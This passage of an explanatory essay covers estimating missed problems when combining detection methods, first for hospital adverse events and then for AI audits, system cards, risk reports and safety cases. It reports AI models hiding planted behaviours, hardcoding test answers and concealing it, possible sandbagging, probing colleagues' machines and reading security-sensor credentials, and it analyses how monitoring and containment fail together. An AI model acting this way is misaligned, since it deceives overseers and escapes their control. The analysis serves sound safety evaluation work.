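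| Pharmacists and record review, drug errors only | 30 | 14 | 3 | 140 | 99 |

The Swedish study's estimate of six missed events is the lowest and probably the least trustworthy as a measure of all harm. Both teams relied on what staff had written down, so the formula can estimate only how many recorded events both teams overlooked. When the teams reconsidered events they had missed, their totals rose to 155 and 137, which suggests that the second team missed events mainly because it did not read the records carefully enough.

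The Dutch reports from staff and patients give an estimate of 90 events, but the true number is at least 498, because record review had already found that many. Some events are probably more visible than others to both staff and patients, which would make the two sources positively dependent. Chance could also explain the low estimate, since independent reports covering ten and nine of 498 events would share at least one about 17% of the time.

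Dependence can also be negative. If a pharmacist corrects a prescription before the patient takes the drug, a reviewer is less likely to find a problem in the patient's record. The two methods then overlap less than independent ones would, so the estimate of 99 missed drug errors is probably too high.

Even the English estimate of 172 missed incidents seems too high when harmful incidents are analysed separately from the rest. Of the 188 harmless incidents found, 167 were in the notes, 48 were in staff reports and 27 were in both, which gives an estimate of 109 missed. All six harmful incidents that staff reported were also in the notes, so the formula gives zero missed for that group, and the total is 109 instead of 172. The notes captured a larger share of harmful incidents than of harmless ones, while reports captured a smaller share. Combining the two groups therefore lowered the overlap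 relative to what chance would produce, which raised the estimate.

Finding all six reported harmful incidents in the notes doesn't show that the notes were complete either. If the notes contained only 61% of harmful incidents, all six would still have appeared there about 5% of the time, and the true number of harmful incidents would be about 223, not 136.

At the other extreme, two methods may find no events in common. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) compared five methods with the help of five family doctors. The methods found 68 events, and no event was found by more than one method. When there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The lack of overlap could mean that there were many more events, or that each method detected a different kind.

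### What a third method can settle

A third method can partly check whether the first two are dependent, because it supplies a set of known events on which to compare them. Suppose a third method finds 36 events in the example with 40, 30 and 12. The first method found 14 of these 36, the second found 12, and both found six. Neither found the other 16. Among the 36, the odds that the second method found an event are 6 to 8 if the first did and 6 to 16 if it didn't. The ratio of these odds is 2. Independence would give a ratio of 1, so this indicates positive dependence.

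The same correction applies to events the third method didn't find. Of these, the first two methods found six in common, the first alone found 20 and the second alone found 12. With an odds ratio of 2, the number that all three missed is 2 × 20 × 12 / 6, or 80. Adding the 16 new events brings the total missed by the first two methods to 96, more than twice the original estimate of 42.

But this calculation assumes that the odds ratio is the same among events the third method missed as among those it found. Nobody can check this, because doing so would require counting the events that every method missed. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that every estimate of this kind needs some untestable assumption about the unseen cases. Two models can fit the observed data equally well yet give arbitrarily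 different totals.

With two methods, the assumption can be written as a single number, the odds ratio θ between them, and the number of missed events is θ × bc/a. In the original example, a θ of 0.5 gives 21 missed events, 1 gives 42, 2 gives 84 and 4 gives 168, and all four values fit the observed 12, 28 and 18 exactly. Researchers who know how the methods work can often rule out part of this range. A θ below 1 would be surprising for two reviews of the same records, for example. If no assumption can be justified, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against giving any estimate. The 58 events that the methods found would still be a valid minimum for the total.

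## How AI developers and evaluators combine evidence

Unlike hospital researchers, AI researchers can sometimes count the problems that every method missed, because they can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see how often an audit finds it. *AuditBench* did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

Each of the 14 behaviours has four model versions. Two learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess. Half got a milder form of this training, and half got a stricter form that also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away.

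An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each version without knowing what to look for. It could always chat with the audited model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a grader matched any of them to the planted behaviour. In each set-up, the agent audited every version 16 times, for a total of 896 audits.

Black-box tools use only a model's input and output text, while white-box tools read or alter its activations. Three of the black-box tools also had a version in which a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results to the agent.

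| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a plain piece of text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that someone else began, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

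These are hit rates under a generous standard. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate. An agent that always makes ten guesses would make ten false accusations against a harmless model. Without a false-alarm rate, an overseer can't turn any of these figures into a likelihood ratio.

### Why reading internals added little

White-box tools helped most where audits were fairly easy. On versions that had learned from documents and had the milder training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The best black-box tool reached 86.6% on the same versions. On versions with the stricter training, the agent succeeded slightly less often with white-box tools than with chat alone. On the hardest versions, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate and none raised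 it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A second channel of evidence is most valuable in cases where the first often fails. But here the same training made the models hard to audit by almost any method, much as difficult inputs made independently written programs fail together.

In some cases a white-box tool did help the agent find a planted behaviour it had missed by chatting. The agent found scepticism about regulating AI in only one of 16 audits by chatting, but in eight with a tool that breaks activations down into labelled concepts and in 14 with activation oracles. However, it found the same behaviour in 15 audits with two of the black-box tools with helpers. None of the white-box tools helped it find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, which it found in 14 or 15 of 16 audits with the tool that wrote the user's next message.

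The researchers also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, and they give three reasons. First, the agent often used tools badly or not at all. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. Second, some tools misled the agent. Steering models towards honesty, for example, made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued those false leads. Third, the agent often failed to turn evidence into the right guess. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code, and hid this. Evidence from a white-box tool pointed towards programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

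The Petri result shows how a second source can displace the first. Agents with Petri's summaries found a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, compared with 60. After reading the summaries, agents questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of these audits they used the questions to test ideas taken from Petri. An overseer could avoid this by having separate agents do the two audits and pooling their guesses. *AuditBench* does not measure how well that would work, because it added one tool at a time to a single agent's audit.

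The ranking of tools may also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion suits models that learned from documents, but it might not reveal a hidden objective that arose by accident in ordinary training. The white-box tools might also do better with a more capable agent, or on models that the planting damaged less.

### When a model voices its bias

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found some evidence that carelessly planting a quirk in a model can make a white-box tool look worse than it is. In 19 models with harmless planted quirks, a simple tool for reading activations revealed the quirk more clearly when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

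Their main experiment gives a clearer picture of dependence between channels. They planted one of three biases in small models that answered medical questions:

- diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women;
- choosing aggressive treatment for young patients;
- choosing low doses for Asian patients.

The researchers trained the models only on which answer to pick, so the training data included no explanation of the bias. When the models later reasoned step by step, some mentioned the patient's sex, age or race as a reason and others didn't. For each of 163 models, an auditing model saw ten biased answers, questioned the model that gave them and described the bias it suspected. A judge scored each description from 1 to 5.

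Black-box audits did better on models that stated the bias more often in their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. This is partly expected, because a written explanation gives an auditor a strong clue. The correlation also appears to pool all three biases. Auditors found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between biases.

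Still, the result is a good reason not to count a black-box audit and a chain-of-thought monitor as two independent sources of evidence. Both are likely to miss a bias that the model doesn't put into words, so when neither detects a bias, the overseer has learned mainly that the model didn't state one.

Suppose half of all hidden biases appear in the model's reasoning (the numbers here are invented). A black-box audit finds 90% of the biases that appear there and 20% of those that don't, while a chain-of-thought monitor finds 90% and 10%. Their overall hit rates are 55% and 50%. Together they miss 36.5% of the biases, compared with 22.5% if the two methods were independent.

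If the overseer adds another black-box tool with the same 55% hit rate, the share of biases missed falls to 29%. If the overseer instead adds a probe that finds only 30% of biases, but works equally well whether or not the model's output mentions them, the share falls to 26%. The weaker tool adds more here because it fails on different cases. *AuditBench* ranks tools one at a time, so its rankings can't show this.

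But real white-box tools may not be so independent. Wang and colleagues found that all three of their tools helped with the racial bias, which auditors already found most easily. For the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the audit score by 0.21 points. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy also revealed more about the bias in their reasoning and in a readout of their activations. A developer therefore has to measure how much the tools overlap for the behaviour it is worried about.

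### Verdicts in system cards

When developers assess a real model, they have no known right answer to check their findings against. OpenAI's assessment of Astra drew on planted temptations, simulated office work, tests of the model's written reasoning and results from outside evaluators. Anthropic's assessments also use model activations to look for evaluation awareness. Developers then have to turn these findings into a verdict, and in recent system cards Anthropic does this by comparing models.

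Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. It concludes overall that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier of capabilities beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, an earlier and more capable model that Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

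This approach combines evidence by judgement, because somebody has to decide which properties are concerning and whether a difference between two models matters. Comparing the models largely cancels out errors that affect both equally, such as those from an overly strict grader. But the verdict on Opus 5 depends on the earlier verdict on Fable 5, so any doubt about the earlier one carries over. The comparison will also miss any fault that both models share and the tests can't detect.

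*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the models that evaluated Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, and that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that never appears in the text. It concludes that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The criticism seems fair, given how often models make the same mistakes, though using an evaluator model from another company would not necessarily fix the problem.

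There is better evidence that monitored use can supplement tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, and that their use exposed failures the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole run. It then restored limited access.

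OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, so the test covered only known failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other live machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach some that belonged to other employees. Another company might have rated this case as more severe.

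### METR's Frontier Risk Report

A developer usually sees only its own models and incidents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their full chains of thought. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what their models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their systems were improving. METR could then compare its own test results with what the companies knew.

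The 44 incidents in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) provided another kind of evidence. They came from private company reports, cheating in METR's own tests, and public documents such as system cards. For each incident, METR asked how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and what it did to avoid detection.

Using the same two questions makes incidents from different companies easier to compare, but it doesn't make the sample representative. METR knows how many times it ran its own tests, but not how many incidents the companies failed to notice or chose not to report, so 44 is a count of known cases and can't be converted into a rate. A company that monitors its agents carefully may also contribute more incidents than one that doesn't.

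Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, groups METR's six main findings under means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity. An agent needs all three to cause harm deliberately, so strong evidence that one is missing would be reassuring even if the other two were present. The evidence under the three headings is not independent, however, because a more capable agent has more means and may also be better at finding opportunities.

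The headings organise the evidence, and METR then weighs it by judgement. Readers can't fully reproduce that judgement, because METR wrote private reports for the companies and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence was published. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have provided access and computing credits. METR therefore has less financial reason to be lenient, but it still needs the companies' cooperation for its next report.

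### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who receives documents from a developer can miss whatever the developer left out. Embedded assessment is meant to solve this by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. They can talk to staff, look at live systems and follow up on anything unexpected.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts at such assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second was the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The Anthropic assessment is the better evidence that embedding adds something, because Anthropic's own staff and tests had not found these vulnerabilities. But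 one evaluator at one company is a small sample, and nobody has compared embedding with having an outsider spend the same three weeks testing remotely.

Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments that cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls on what those agents can access, and the models' alignment. For monitoring, an evaluator would check whether the system covers important activity and flags harm reliably, and whether staff respond properly to the flags. Checking staff responses would have been useful at OpenAI in June, when staff saw an alert and let the evaluation continue.

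The proposal's many rules govern access and publication, and evaluators would still use their judgement to decide how much weight each finding deserves and which concerns count as serious. Evaluators should get any information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and should publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

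The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. This would make it easier to get a second reading of the evidence and more complete records, but many of those records would still come from the company's own systems. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months may also come to share their assumptions, which is a good reason to keep some evaluators outside the company who form their own view first.

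Embedded assessment is still mostly voluntary. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. An annual audit is a weaker requirement than continuous access, but it doesn't depend on the developer's invitation.

### How a safety case joins its arguments

A safety case has to explain how its findings fit together, whereas a system card can present its findings side by side and leave readers to connect them. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to adapt them to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

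A safety case combines its claims by a rule, which may require every claim to hold or at least one of them. Somebody also has to weigh the evidence together and decide, largely by judgement, how well it supports each claim.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses a chain of four claims about a system trained by having models argue against each other:

1. Training has come close to a point where no debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
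2. At such a point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate will stay below a set limit during deployment.
4. A system with errors below that limit can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

The fourth claim could be true and still provide no protection, because it applies only if the first three have established the error rate. Those three depend on people, or simulations of people, rewarding correct answers reliably enough. If people consistently approve one kind of wrong answer, the system may make that mistake far more often than the fourth claim allows. The fourth claim also has to account for mistakes that occur together. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a million decisions would include 1,000 mistakes. These might be harmless if scattered but disastrous if they all affected the same security control.

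Long chains of argument require high confidence in every part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small piece of an argument that a model would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The piece has seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole piece requires about 99.3% confidence in each. With 95% confidence in each component, multiplying the seven gives only 70%.

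Barrett and colleagues caution that this result assumes independent claims that must all hold. Shared errors make a second monitor less useful, since it is supposed to catch what the first missed, but they help when seven claims must all hold, because there are then fewer ways for at least one to fail. If the seven claims were always true or false together, 95% confidence in each would give 95% confidence in the whole. At the other extreme, if their errors never overlapped, the doubts would add up, and seven doubts of 0.7% would still leave about 95%. So 99.3% confidence per claim is enough in any case, and the requirement could be lower if the developer can show how the claims are related.

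Estimating those percentages is the harder problem. Barrett and colleagues propose having language models act as a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, although models that share errors shouldn't count as separate experts. The researchers found numerical confidence hard to establish but thought that trying to estimate it could still improve a safety case.

### The review of DeepMind's case

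Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six people reviewed the case for about a day a week over three months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for clearly setting out its argument and many of its doubts. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision.

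The case has two branches. The first is the claim that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth as good as that of the most skilled people, and basic situational awareness, which means knowing about itself and its circumstances and being able to use that knowledge. The second is the claim that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If the first claim is right, showing that Gemini lacked one of them is enough to make the case.

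This means the case can still hold if one set of tests is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that Gemini has each ability despite the test results, and the errors are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But a model that deliberately underperformed, known as sandbagging, could fail both sets of tests. If sandbagging accounted for half of each 10% chance, the chance that Gemini had both abilities would be about 5%. The reviewers note that DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging.

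The reviewers also dispute that harm requires both situational awareness and stealth. A model with little situational awareness might get the information it needs from its instructions, and one with little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommend that DeepMind show that both abilities are missing. If each finding still has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, requiring both findings would lower confidence in the case from 99% to 81% with the same test results.

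The evidence for the second branch was also less varied than the number of tests suggested. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability would fail each test 30% of the time, while a model without it would always fail. Eleven independent failures would reduce the odds that a model has the ability by a factor of more than 500,000, but the factor is only 37 if the nine similar tests count as one.

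The reviewers considered using likelihood ratios but reported their conclusions in words, because the numbers would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on the abilities these tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but did not find its outputs directly useful.

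The first branch, an argument about what the model can't do, depends on how well people and monitors supervise the model. DeepMind argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the same level of stealth. If monitoring is weaker than expected, a model needs less stealth to do harm, and the same test scores are less reassuring. A developer that presented this inability argument and a monitoring argument as two separate safeguards would count some of the same protection twice.

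The reviewers found only a short passage supporting the oversight assumption, and offered two counterexamples. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 cost more than $460 million. Neither required stealth. But the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or large numbers of casualties, so Knight Capital falls short of their threshold. CrowdStrike meets it and is the better example. Both were accidents, though, so neither shows how often oversight would stop someone who meant to do harm.

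### Alignment, containment and monitoring

The same question of hidden reliance applies to OpenAI's safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI described its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. It had paused some training for two weeks while it hardened and tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. In a safety case, these safeguards would support the arguments that training makes the model unlikely to attempt serious misconduct, that containment limits what it can reach, and that monitoring catches what it tries.

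The arguments partly depend on one another. OpenAI needs to monitor its models' reasoning to judge whether training has made them well behaved or only better at recognising tests. This monitoring depends on containment, because agents that escape may reach the systems used to monitor them. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security sensors. Containment also depends on monitoring, because somebody has to notice when an agent escapes.

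If each of the three safeguards failed 10% of the time and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in one of 1,000 cases. But if monitoring failed half the time once agents had escaped containment, all three would fail together in one of 200. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's records and credentials on systems the monitored agents can't reach, and then testing the monitor under the assumption that containment has already failed.

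According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's monitoring combines classifiers that read activations with automated investigators. The company gives staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. They can stop a run without a second channel confirming the danger, but they need enough evidence to let it continue. The rule doesn't apply when there is no alert, and it doesn't set how much evidence of alignment, containment and monitoring together would justify releasing a model.
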